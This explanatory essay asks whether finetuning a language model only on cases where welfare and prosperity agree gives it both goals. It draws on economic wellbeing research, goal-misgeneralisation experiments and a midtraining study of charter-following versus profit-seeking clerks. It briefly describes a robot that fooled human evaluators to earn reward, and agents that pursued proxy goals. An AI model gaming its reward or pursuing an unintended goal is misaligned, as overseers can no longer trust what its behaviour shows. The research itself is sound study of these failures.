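# Can a model finetuned on both welfare and prosperity capture both goals?

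## What is the proposal, and what would it mean to capture both goals?

Finetuning means training an already trained model further, on a smaller set of examples, preferences or rewards, to change how it behaves. A language model first learns to continue any passage by training on a very large body of text. Developers can then finetune it into an assistant that answers questions and declines certain requests. They can also finetune it towards an aim, such as welfare (how well people's lives go) or prosperity (how much a society earns and produces).

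The same action often serves both welfare and prosperity. If a model is asked how a poor district should spend a grant, it might suggest a clinic or a road, and either would probably improve people's lives and raise their incomes. Because of this overlap, one proposal is to finetune a model on both goals at once and treat the result as having a single merged goal.

### The argument

The proposal rests on a short argument:

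1. Welfare and prosperity call for similar outputs.
2. A model finetuned on both would produce those outputs.
3. So the model would have both goals.

Economic data can test the claim that the outputs are similar. The claim about training is plausible, at least for questions that resemble the training data. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises alone, because a model with only one of the goals would produce the shared outputs too. A model that cared only about prosperity would recommend the clinic, since healthy people work more. So would a model that cared only about welfare, and so would a model that had only learned that people approve of answers like clinics. The training data fit all three models equally well, which is called underspecification, and something outside that data can determine which one training produces. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues,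 2026) reports that two models given identical finetuning ended up with different values.

A defender could repair the argument by adding the premise that training tends to produce the model that cares about both goals rather than any of the others. A defender could also say that the difference rarely matters, because situations in which the goals require different behavior are few or unimportant. Replying that "having a goal" means nothing more than behaving in a certain way doesn't help much. On that reading, the model still has to behave as if it had both goals in those situations, and the shared outputs are no evidence that it will.

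### How finetuning works

The simplest kind of finetuning is imitation. A developer collects questions with example answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable, given the questions. In this proposal, each example answer would serve both welfare and prosperity.

A developer can also train on preferences. In the usual procedure, which Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) set out in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

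P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The data doesn't include the reason for each choice, so someone who prefers the clinic because it will save lives produces the same entry as someone who prefers it because it will cut sick leave.

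In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a reward model or a short program. OpenAI's developer reference page *ReinforcementMethod object* calls the scorer a "grader". One of the simplest graders compares the answer with a reference text, which works for arithmetic. For aims that are hard to write down, such as welfare, developers usually turn to human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes hard-to-specify problems as the main reason learning from human feedback emerged.

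All of these methods have an objective, which is whatever the training signal rewards, but the model can end up acting on a different goal. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes an early experiment that used human judgements to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, and the evaluators rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

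Stanczak and colleagues compare the general problem to an incomplete contract. A developer offers the model a reward for certain behaviour, as an employer offers pay for certain work. No contract covers every situation, and the reward reflects human values only within the scenarios that designers or annotators provided. Outside those scenarios, the model may exploit a gap in the specification. It may also have complied all along without adopting the intended goal.

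### Where welfare and prosperity part

Prosperity is easier to measure than welfare. It is usually measured by income or production per person, such as gross domestic product (GDP) per capita. Welfare includes consumption, but also health, leisure, security and satisfaction, and people disagree about how to combine these. The Gradient essay *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* argues that raising GDP is worthwhile only as far as it improves lives, and concedes that researchers have no consensus on what wellbeing is.

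Economists use a social welfare function to rank or score every possible state of an economy. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) explains how the weights in such a function can give priority to certain groups of people or balance different objectives. So a developer who wants to train on welfare has to choose a function and its weights, even before considering prosperity. Two developers who choose differently could both train on "welfare" and get models that rank the same policies differently.

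An agreement case is a situation where the same choice is best for both goals. For example, a vaccination programme reduces illness, deaths and missed work. A conflict case is a situation where the best choice for one goal differs from the best choice for the other, such as deciding whether to permit a profitable plant that pollutes the air. The plant raises wages and output but harms the health of people downwind.

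The available options help determine which kind of case it is. If the owners could fit a filter and still make a profit, a filtered plant might be better than no plant by both standards. A simulation of US public-health policy in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) showed something similar. When the simulated states gave health more weight, their health scores rose and their economic scores fell. When the federal government gave health more weight, it paid subsidies, which tended to raise both scores at state level. The federal economic score fell because of the cost of borrowing, so part of the conflict had moved to the federal budget.

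Some conflicts between welfare and prosperity are large. In *Economic World Model* (2026), AI agents used a simulated economy to choose tax policies that would improve welfare. Welfare rose by 34.40%, while GDP fell by 11.11%. The goals can also conflict in narrower business tasks. In one task from *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), AI agents built a recommendation system. Teams of agents found solutions that brought in more views than single agents' solutions did, but also recommended a higher share of articles containing misinformation.

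### What "capture both" could mean

On the most modest reading, a model captures both goals if it gives good answers by both standards when welfare and prosperity favour the same choice. Such a model would back the vaccination programme and the clinic. This is worth having and easy to test, but a competent model with only one of the goals would pass the same test.

A more demanding reading is that the model makes the intended trade-off when the goals conflict, which requires someone to decide what that trade-off is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that permitting the plant scores 3 for welfare and 9 for prosperity, and that refusing it scores 7 and 4. If welfare gets a share w of the total weight and prosperity gets the rest, permitting scores 9 − 6w and refusing scores 4 + 3w. The two are equal at w = 5/9, so a model that gives welfare half the weight permits the plant, and a model that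 gives it 60% refuses. Both models give weight to both goals, and questions about vaccination would not distinguish them, because an option that is better on both counts scores higher under any positive weights. The trade-off could also be a rule, for example that no gain in output justifies more than a certain risk to health.

The remaining reading also requires the model to make the same trade-off in unfamiliar situations. A developer might train it on questions about national policy, then use it in a hospital's purchasing department, where the sums are smaller, the people affected are patients, and nobody mentions welfare or prosperity. A model could learn the right answers about polluting plants and still fail to make the same trade-off when choosing between a cheap ventilator and a safe one.

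A model *reliably* captures both goals if it gives good answers where the goals agree, makes the intended trade-off where they conflict, and makes the same trade-off in situations that training did not cover. The short argument at the start supports only the claim that the model gives good answers where the goals agree.

### What "combined" could mean

"Finetuned on both" is also ambiguous. In its purest form, the proposal calls for data on which the goals agree. Such data are comparatively easy to collect because nobody has to choose between health and income to write an example, but for the same reason they contain no information about how to make that choice.

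A developer could instead label the data by each goal in turn. The published project closest to the proposal, by David Shapiro, does this. Its description, *Core Objective Functions*, lists three goals for an AI system: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. The project's finetuned model is dated October 2021. Each input is a situation followed by the name of one goal. In the example, someone is confused about applying to college, and the label is "Reduce suffering". The answer describes the person's distress, gives possible causes (perhaps nobody in the family has been to college) and suggests whom to ask for help.

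The user thus picks the goal for each query. The format can't include an example in which raising prosperity causes some suffering, so any weighing of the two goals has to happen elsewhere. In *Implementing Core Objective Functions for safe, benevolent, and trustworthy AGI*, Shapiro recommends adding the model's outputs to a chatbot's "internal thoughts" to push it towards prosocial decisions. He reports early success and gives a demonstration, but calls the first dataset somewhat limited.

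Readers objected that the goals were too vague for this purpose. In the forum thread *What is a heuristic imperative?*, where Shapiro gave his goals a new name, one reply pointed out that every politician might agree with reducing suffering and increasing prosperity "yet do nothing". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment* thought the goals were a reasonable starting point for the AI of the time but "thoroughly insufficient".

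*AGI Alignment Experiments* tested the same goals in a small experiment that used prompting rather than finetuning. It put the goals into the instructions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and fed a summary of the model's output back to it for twenty rounds. The write-up describes the run as stable, but in the last round the model wrote that the goals were consistent, and then that the list should put suffering and understanding first and leave prosperity out. This is an anecdote from one run of an old model that was prone to rambling, but it shows that a model can call two goals consistent and drop one of them in the same paragraph.

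The third option is to combine both goals into one score, most simply by adding them with fixed weights, and to train on that score. The score ranks every option, so there is a right answer even when the goals conflict. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) took a similar approach, training GPT-4o to imitate example answers derived from explicit utility functions (formulas that score outcomes). The examples came from economics games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. The finetuned agents were more self-consistent than the original GPT-4o in three such games. This is good evidence that models can learn a stated trade-off, although these games closely resemble the training data.

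*Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, a set of research slides, describes an agent whose choices affected shareholders, employees, consumers and society. Without finetuning, the agent favoured the people inside the company. Describing the organisation's identity to the agent shifted its decisions only part of the way. Finetuning it on explicit utility functions gave steadier trade-offs in new scenarios, within a stylised economic environment.

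The trade-off can also come from people instead of a formula. *Utility Engineering* (2025) trains a model to choose between two outcomes with probabilities that match the share of a group, such as a citizen assembly, that prefers each one. If 70% of the assembly would rather live in the cleaner town than the richer one, the training loss is lowest when the model picks the cleaner town with probability 0.7. All these methods require somebody to decide conflict cases in advance, which training on agreement cases was meant to avoid.

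### The case for the proposal

Finetuning one model on both goals takes less work than maintaining two models. A developer with separate welfare and prosperity models would have to train, test and run both, and would still need a way to choose between them when their outputs conflicted. Another option is a model whose balance between objectives a user can adjust. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues) finds that existing methods for building such models either take a lot of compute to train or steer the model only weakly. Merging the goals avoids that extra compute, but users can't adjust the balance.

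The more interesting argument is that each goal may correct errors in measuring the other. Income figures miss unpaid care and clean air, and satisfaction surveys vary with mood and question wording. An answer that scores well on one measure because of that measure's flaws will often score badly on the other. If both scores track the same underlying good, and their errors are independent with equal variance, their average has half the error variance of either. If the errors have a correlation of c, the variance falls to (1 + c)/2 of the original, so the benefit shrinks to zero as c approaches 1. The argument also assumes that a gap between the scores is an error. In the case of the polluting plant, the gap reflects real harm to the neighbours, which averaging would treat as noise.

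Training on many good aims at once has also had some success. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on fifteen traits together, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Data for these traits made up 5% of the training mixture. The researchers also trained a baseline model with the same amount of compute but without this data. The new model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on only three evaluations.

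The page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* on the website If Anyone Builds It describes an earlier experiment in which training a model to write flawed code made it behave badly in many other ways. It treats this result as a hopeful but minor sign that good behaviours could also arrive together, and mainly as evidence about relatively weak AI systems.

The OpenAI experiment is encouraging for welfare and prosperity, with one large qualification. Jagadeesh and colleagues deliberately filled their data with competing values and conflicting interests, and attached criteria for a good response to each example. A model finetuned only on questions where welfare and prosperity agree would have had neither practice at hard cases nor criteria for answering them well.

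## How often do welfare and prosperity call for the same choice?

A developer who trains only on cases where welfare and prosperity agree loses little if the two rarely conflict. Economists have compared welfare with income for decades, but mostly across countries or across people with different incomes. A model has to choose between options, so these comparisons apply less directly to its task than they seem to.

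### Putting a value on leisure and long lives

Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combined consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into a single measure of welfare. To compare France with the United States, they imagined someone about to live a random person's life in one of the two countries. France's welfare relative to America's is the factor by which everyone's consumption in the United States would have to be multiplied for this person to have no preference between the countries. If the factor is 0.9, French welfare is 90% of the American level.

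To calculate the factor, Jones and Klenow give each year of life a value, which is a constant, plus the logarithm of that year's consumption, plus a term for leisure. Because of the logarithm, doubling a poor person's consumption adds as much as doubling a rich person's, so an unequal country scores lower than an equal one with the same average. In a simplified version without growth or discounting, the factor λ for France is:

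ln λ = ln(c_F / c_US) + v(l_F) − v(l_US) − ½(σ_F² − σ_US²) + u_F × (e_F − e_US) / e_US

Here c is average consumption, v(l) is the value of leisure, σ is the standard deviation of log consumption (a measure of inequality), e is life expectancy, and u_F is the value of an average year lived in France.

In 2005, French income per person was about 67% of the American level. The French also consumed a smaller share of their income, which lowers the ratio to 58%. They lived to about 80 on average and Americans to about 77, and accounting for this raises the ratio back to 67%. More leisure in France raises it to 73%, a more equal distribution of consumption to 81%, and a more equal distribution of leisure to 92%. These adjustments close most of the income gap, but the United States is still ahead on both measures.

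Across the 13 countries for which Jones and Klenow had detailed household data, welfare and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98, but the two measures differ by about 35% in the median country. The correlation can be high despite these gaps because incomes vary so much between countries. If one country is ten times as rich as another, a 35% correction to either won't change their order. Measured by welfare instead of GDP per person, Western Europe moves closer to the United States, while many developing countries fall further behind, partly because people there die younger.

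The 0.98 is high partly because the welfare measure includes consumption, and people in rich countries consume more. The measure also omits a lot. For example, it counts air pollution that shortens lives, but not pollution that only makes them unpleasant. In their appendix, Jones and Klenow add that the measure describes a single year and assumes that leisure and mortality at each age stay fixed, so it works poorly for countries in transition.

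### Does more income make people happier?

Another approach is to survey people about how happy or satisfied they are, or ask them to place their life on a ladder that runs from the worst possible life to the best. Researchers call the answers subjective well-being. Unlike Jones and Klenow's index, these answers don't have income built in, so any link with income is more informative.

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found in such surveys that richer people were happier than poorer people within a country. But he found little sign that richer countries were happier than poorer ones, or that countries became happier as they grew. He concluded that "raising the incomes of all does not increase the happiness of all". He attributed this to people judging their income against the norm in their society, which rises when everyone's income rises. Richard Layard, another economist, later argued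 that a country's happiness appears to be independent of its income once it has more than $15,000 per head.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, replied that Easterlin had too little data to see the link. His early comparisons covered a handful of countries, many with similar incomes. Stevenson and Wolfers compared well-being with the logarithm of GDP per person in later and larger surveys, including a 2006 Gallup poll with ladder answers from 131 countries. In the Gallup data, the correlation was 0.82, and each doubling of GDP per person was associated with a rise in well-being of about 0.29 within-country standard deviations. They found no income level beyond which the link stopped.

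They also found that the slope between rich and poor people within a country is similar to the slope between rich and poor countries. This counts against Easterlin's explanation, because if only relative income mattered, the slope between countries should be close to zero.

The evidence on growth over time is weaker. Stevenson and Wolfers re-examined Japan, Europe and the United States and found that happiness rose as economies grew, but how much it rose is quite uncertain. Long series are scarce, and small changes to a survey can distort them. In one American survey, reordering the questions shifted reported happiness a great deal. Stevenson and Wolfers also describe their results as correlations and don't try to show that income causes happiness. Something else, such as competent government, could raise both.

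Researchers have also disagreed about whether individuals' happiness keeps rising with income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income and then levelled off at about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000* (2021) found no levelling off, using over a million reports people made on their phones.

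Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked on the problem together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three reanalysed the phone data from 33,391 employed US adults, who had answered "How do you feel right now?" several times a day on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. They split incomes at $100,000 and calculated separate slopes for the least happy people, the happiest people and the groups in between.

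Both earlier results were partly right. Among the least happy 15%, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. Among people in the middle, it kept rising at about the same rate, and among the happiest, it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The 2010 study used yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt enjoyment during a lot of the previous day. Most people with high incomes said yes, so the questions could measure decreases in unhappiness but not further increases in happiness.

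The overall effect of income on happiness is small. The correlation between happiness and log income was 0.09, and median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000. Other circumstances have small effects too. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

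### Rich countries and meaning

So far, the better data have supported the view that income and welfare go together. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) complicates this by covering more aspects of life. It surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries, and its index averages twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

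Many developed countries scored higher on financial security and on how people rated their lives overall, but often lower on meaning, relationship quality and helping others. Middle-income countries such as Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines did better on those three measures. Indonesia had the highest average on the index and Japan the lowest. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, countries with higher GDP per person tended to have slightly lower averages.

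Israel and Poland are exceptions to the pattern, coming second and fifth. The study covered only 22 countries, none of them low-income, so it can't show what happens when people escape extreme poverty. People may also read a question about purpose differently in Japanese and Indonesian, or use a ten-point scale differently, and VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating the averages as rankings. They suggest that much of the divergence could come from declining religious practice in richer countries, and they don't claim that growth destroys meaning.

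Within countries, the same study found that people in better material circumstances mostly flourish more. Employed people averaged 7.20 out of 10, and unemployed people looking for work averaged 6.51. Adults whose families had found it very difficult to get by during their childhood scored 0.27 points lower than those whose families had got by, after adjustment for other childhood circumstances. So anyone who used the national averages to predict how a job programme would affect flourishing would probably get the direction wrong.

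### The result depends on the definition

These studies differ in both their data and their definitions of welfare. Someone can be satisfied with life as a whole and still feel miserable on a given day. *Income Trajectories and Subjective Well-Being* notes some evidence that long-term changes in national income are more closely related to people's judgements of their lives than to their emotions.

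| Definition of welfare | Compared across | Relation with income |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, leisure, lifespan and inequality (Jones and Klenow) | 13 countries | Correlation of 0.98 |
| Position on the ladder of life (Stevenson and Wolfers) | 131 countries | Correlation of 0.82 |
| Mood during the day (Killingsworth and colleagues) | 33,391 US adults | Correlation of 0.09 |
| Twelve-question flourishing index (VanderWeele and colleagues) | 22 countries | Slightly negative |
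| Meaning and purpose (VanderWeele and colleagues) | 22 countries | Negative |

The figure for mood isn't directly comparable with the others because it describes individuals, not countries. An individual's happiness also depends on temperament, health and luck, and much of that variation cancels out in a national average. But this can't explain the difference between the ladder and the flourishing index, since both rows compare countries.

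A small change to a definition can reverse the ranking of two countries. The flourishing index puts Brazil well ahead of Sweden (7.63 to 7.04) when it leaves out its two questions on financial security, but slightly behind (7.02 to 7.10) when it includes them. VanderWeele and colleagues publish both versions because they take no position on whether money is part of wellbeing or only a cause of it.

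The definition of welfare also determines which decisions are conflict cases. Suppose a model has to advise on a scheme that would move villagers to better-paid jobs in a distant city. The scheme may well be an agreement case if welfare means their position on the ladder, but it could easily be a conflict case if welfare means relationships and a sense of purpose. The conflict rate, which is the share of comparisons where the better answer for welfare differs from the better answer for prosperity, therefore depends on the definition of welfare and the set of questions.

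### Is growth the most dependable route to welfare?

Defenders of growth can argue that income is the most dependable means to welfare without claiming that the two are the same. A richer society can pay for clinics and clean water, and its people can take some of their gains as shorter working hours. Growth also spares a government from deciding what a good life is, because people can spend their extra income on whatever they value. When surveys around the world ask what would make people happier or more satisfied, money is one of the usual answers, along with health and family. Stevenson and Wolfers's results support the case for growth, and so does the absence of a general plateau in the phone data.

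Critics reply that measures of wealth become a poor guide to what people value, especially once basic needs are met. On this view, governments should aim at welfare directly, and Layard argues for an explicit policy of maximising subjective well-being. The critics can point to the low scores for meaning in rich countries and to how little income seems to affect daily mood. They can also use their opponents' logarithm to support their case. If well-being rises with log income, an additional $1,000 a year adds about twenty times as much well-being for someone on $2,000 as for someone on $50,000, so each extra dollar of growth in rich countries adds less and less welfare.

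The claim that welfare stops rising above some level of national income now looks wrong, at least when welfare is measured by people's overall ratings of their lives. The critics have a stronger case about meaning and relationships, though that evidence is recent and covers few countries. For a poor country, both sides would usually recommend growth, which gives the proposal many cases where the two goals agree. But many of a model's users live in rich countries and ask about smaller matters than national development.

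### From countries to single decisions

Two goals can be highly correlated across countries and still rank the options in a single decision differently. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve) with correlation r, the share of randomly chosen pairs that they rank in opposite orders is arccos(r)/π. That share is about 6% for a correlation of 0.98. For 0.82, the correlation in the Gallup data, it would be about 19% of pairs of countries.

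The correlation also falls when the things being compared have similar incomes. In Stevenson and Wolfers's data, the correlation between life satisfaction and log GDP per person was 0.53 in the 1981–84 wave of the World Values Survey, which covered mostly wealthy countries. It was about 0.7 in the three later waves, which included more poor countries. The slope was much the same in every wave, but when incomes are similar, other influences on satisfaction have more effect on how countries rank. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.53 means that life satisfaction and GDP per person rank about 32% of pairs in opposite orders.

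The options in a single decision are usually closer still. Two bus routes that a town council is choosing between may differ by a fraction of a percent in their effect on local income, but by a lot in noise, journey times and who can reach the hospital. The correlation between welfare and prosperity across rich and poor countries is almost no help in judging which route is better for welfare. The correlation among the options depends on how much they differ in income relative to everything else that affects people's lives. It survives if both differences shrink together, but mostly disappears if only the income difference shrinks. A model that searches for an extreme option may also leave the range in which anyone has measured the correlation.

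Some kinds of decision separate the goals regularly:

- Pollution. In the earlier example of the polluting plant, GDP would count the plant's output and also the medical care its neighbours pay for, but not their discomfort.
- Working hours. Longer hours raise output and reduce leisure. France's additional leisure, in Jones and Klenow's calculation, was worth about as much as 9% more consumption.
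- Unpaid care. If a man leaves his job to look after his mother, GDP falls by his wages, and the care he gives her adds nothing to it. If he goes back to work and pays a carer, GDP rises twice. His mother may prefer either arrangement.
- Distribution. Suppose a reform gives $2,000 a year to a household on $200,000 and costs a household on $20,000 half that amount. Total income rises by $1,000. But the richer household gains 1% and the poorer one loses 5%, so if welfare depends on log income, the total falls.
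- Health risks. A mine that cuts spending on ventilation may produce more for less. In the comparison with the United States, France's three additional years of life expectancy were worth about as much as 17% more consumption, so a modest loss of life can outweigh a considerable gain in output.

Economists sometimes disagree about whether a decision belongs on this list. Layard argues that people who work more to get ahead make others feel poorer by comparison, as a factory imposes smoke on its neighbours, and that higher taxes on income or consumption would correct this. If he is right, such a tax could lower output and make people happier, so it would be a conflict case. Stevenson and Wolfers think their results leave a smaller role for such comparisons. If comparisons matter little, the tax loses this justification and would harm both welfare and prosperity unless the revenue pays for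 something valuable. A developer would have to decide who is right before including the question in a set of agreement cases.

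## What does a model learn when both goals gave the same answers in training?

Suppose a developer settles every dispute about how to define welfare and prosperity, then finetunes a model on thousands of questions where both goals favour the same answer. The model will probably answer similar questions well. How it answers questions where the goals conflict depends on what it learned before finetuning and on whether the finetuning data accidentally included a few such questions.

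### Two goals with the same loss

Finetuning by imitation lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the example answers a low probability. For N examples, each with a question x and an answer y, the usual loss is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(y given x)

If two models are equally competent and equally confident, but one has the welfare goal and the other has the prosperity goal, they have the same loss on cases where both goals give the same answer. More of these cases won't separate the models, because each one adds the same amount to both models' total loss.

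Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, leads to the same conclusion:

odds after training = odds before training × P(data given welfare) / P(data given prosperity)

If every example is an agreement case, the fraction is 1, so odds of 3 to 1 in favour of prosperity are still 3 to 1 after a million examples. Conflict cases change the odds. Suppose a model with either goal picks that goal's answer 90% of the time and the other goal's answer 10% of the time. Each conflict case that the developer answers in favour of welfare then multiplies the odds on welfare by 9, so three such cases turn odds of 3 to 1 for prosperity into 243 to 1 for welfare. Real neural networks don't calculate odds like this, and they usually learn far less from each example, but agreement cases still give them no evidence for one goal over the other.

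The odds before training represent inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some patterns more readily than others. In a language model, these biases also depend on the text it was already trained on. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats underspecification as a problem for the whole field, since a network can usually fit its training data using many different patterns. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests measuring the problem by how many different models can fit the same data. It concludes that a good fit can't guarantee good behaviour on new kinds of data, and that developers need to add information about the task.

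### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration comes from a video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. But an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that just heads right play these levels the same way and earn the same reward.

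In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, where a model in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If the agents had got stuck or fallen into a pit, the failure would have been a more ordinary loss of skill.

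Success rates can hide which goal a model learned. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, which got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. Likewise, if both goals give the same answer in most cases on a welfare test, a high score means little unless we know how a model that pursued only prosperity would score.

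Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy, a goal that stands in for the intended one, when it is easier to learn. For example, the proxy might depend on simpler features or offer more frequent signs of progress. In one of their mazes, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way. Training rewarded colour and shape equally, so the preference came from the agents' inductive biases.

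There can also be more than two candidate goals. In another test, Langosco and colleagues let CoinRun agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they went through it and kept moving right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. Two parts of the same agent had learned different goals, neither of which was to get the coin.

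In the game that most resembles welfare and prosperity, an agent needs keys to open chests and earns a reward only when it opens one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding another key was nearly always useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were now useless. Income, like keys, is valuable mainly for what people can do with it. A model trained on the problems of poor countries, where more income nearly always helps, could learn to pursue income for its own sake and keep doing so where extra money does little good.

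When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of CoinRun training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and a larger share of such levels reduced it further. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that agents could learn to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over just the rightmost 20%. But in mazes, agents trained to find cheese near one corner kept using its usual location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. So the variety that is enough for one task may not be enough for another.

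### A choice between a charter and a profit

Game-playing agents start with no knowledge of the world, so they may be a poor guide to language models. The published experiment closest to the proposal, *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), uses language models. They act as clerks who assign crews to trading runs in Dispatch, an invented world of sea trade. A clerk can follow either of two motives.

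One motive is to follow a charter, which Baines and colleagues based loosely on egalitarian principles and which never mentions cost. A crew qualifies for a run if its skill at least matches the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run then goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties are broken by the longest wait, then by the most deferrals that quarter, and finally by the lowest registry rank.

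The other motive is profit. The payment for each run is fixed, so the most profitable crew is simply the cheapest.

In one training example, a run needs three sailors for five days, has a difficulty of 4 and pays 700 coins. Each crew quotes a starting fee, a daily rate per sailor and a supplement for its specialty. For a crew called Kest, the total is 40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405 coins. The same calculation for the other crews gives:

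| Crew | Skill | Total quote | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 | 295 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 | 190 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 | −95 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 | −115 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 | −190 |

All five crews have the required specialty and have completed fewer than three runs that week, but only Kest has enough skill. Kest is therefore the correct choice under the charter, and also the most profitable one. The example answer contains only the run's number and Kest's name. A model that learns to give this answer could be responding to Kest's skill, its price or both.

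Raising Kest's starting fee from 40 to 400 would turn this into a conflict case. Kest's total quote would be 765, which is 1.5 times Uvara's. A clerk following the charter would still choose Kest, at a loss of 65 coins to the operator, while a clerk seeking profit would choose Uvara and make 190. This gap matches the average in the tests, where the charter's choice cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew.

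Baines and colleagues finetuned models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice of crew. The examples came in many styles, including memos, tables and telegraph messages. They then tested each model on 3,000 decisions in which the motives conflicted, written in styles that were not in the finetuning data.

### Models with no earlier lesson in either motive

The control models were trained only on unrelated documents before finetuning. Four of them were versions of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. After finetuning on cases where the two goals agreed, these four chose the cheapest crew in 62 to 74% of cases where the goals conflicted, and the charter's crew in 18 to 29%.

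All the remaining crews together received only 6 or 7% of the runs, so the models weren't guessing at random. They had presumably learned some of the charter's rules from the examples, such as the need for enough skill. Finetuning had also made them competent at the task. Before it, they gave unreadable answers to more than three quarters of the questions.

The preference for profit was weaker in some larger models and varied between similar ones. Four controls based on Gemma 3 27B chose the charter between 26% and 43% of the time. A control based on GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter 37% of the time and profit 55%. An earlier GLM control, trained with a somewhat different recipe, chose the charter 53% of the time and profit 40%. A developer who trained only on cases where the goals agree could change which goal the model usually favors by changing details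 that seem unrelated to either goal.

Baines and colleagues adjusted the range of prices so that control models would choose between the motives roughly evenly. With smaller price differences, the profit motive had lost out. These figures therefore don't measure how strongly language models favour profit in general.

### Different motives from the same examples

Other models did learn a motive first, through midtraining, which is training on ordinary documents between pretraining and finetuning. The documents were synthetic memos, manuals, logbooks and articles about clerks who follow the charter or clerks who seek profit. All the models were then finetuned on the same 8,192 agreement examples.

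When the motives conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air usually followed the one described in its earlier training. The version taught the charter chose the charter's crew in 90% of conflict cases, and the version taught profit chose the cheapest crew in 92%. This closely matches the theory. The finetuning examples fit both motives, so the model's earlier training determined its choice. Li and colleagues relied on the same effect when they gave their models different documents before identical finetuning.

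Smaller models needed more training on charter documents. Gemma 3 12B chose the charter 18% of the time after training on 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these documents, and 65% of the time after 50 million. The 27B model reached 75% after 190 million. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, chose the charter only 11 or 12% of the time, regardless of the amount of training.

The kind of document mattered too. About half the charter documents normally worked through a specific assignment. When Baines and colleagues replaced those with general descriptions, the 12B model's charter share fell from 65% to 37%. The control's share was 22%.

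They also tried to remind models of the charter in other ways. Mentioning it by name in the prompt made no significant difference to the 27B models, although stating all its rules did. In another test, they added phrases to the finetuning answers, such as a sign-off saying that the clerk had acted under the charter. This had no strong effect on a 12B model that had already read about the charter. The result gives some reason to doubt that a developer could settle a model's goal just by adding a short label, such as "this is best for people's welfare", to each answer.

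### The effect of 164 examples

The theory predicts that a few conflict cases could matter more than thousands of agreement cases. To test this, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with conflict cases that all favoured the same motive.

When those examples favoured profit, the charter share of the GLM model trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents fell from 90% to 13%. The share for another version, trained on a billion tokens, still fell to 17%.

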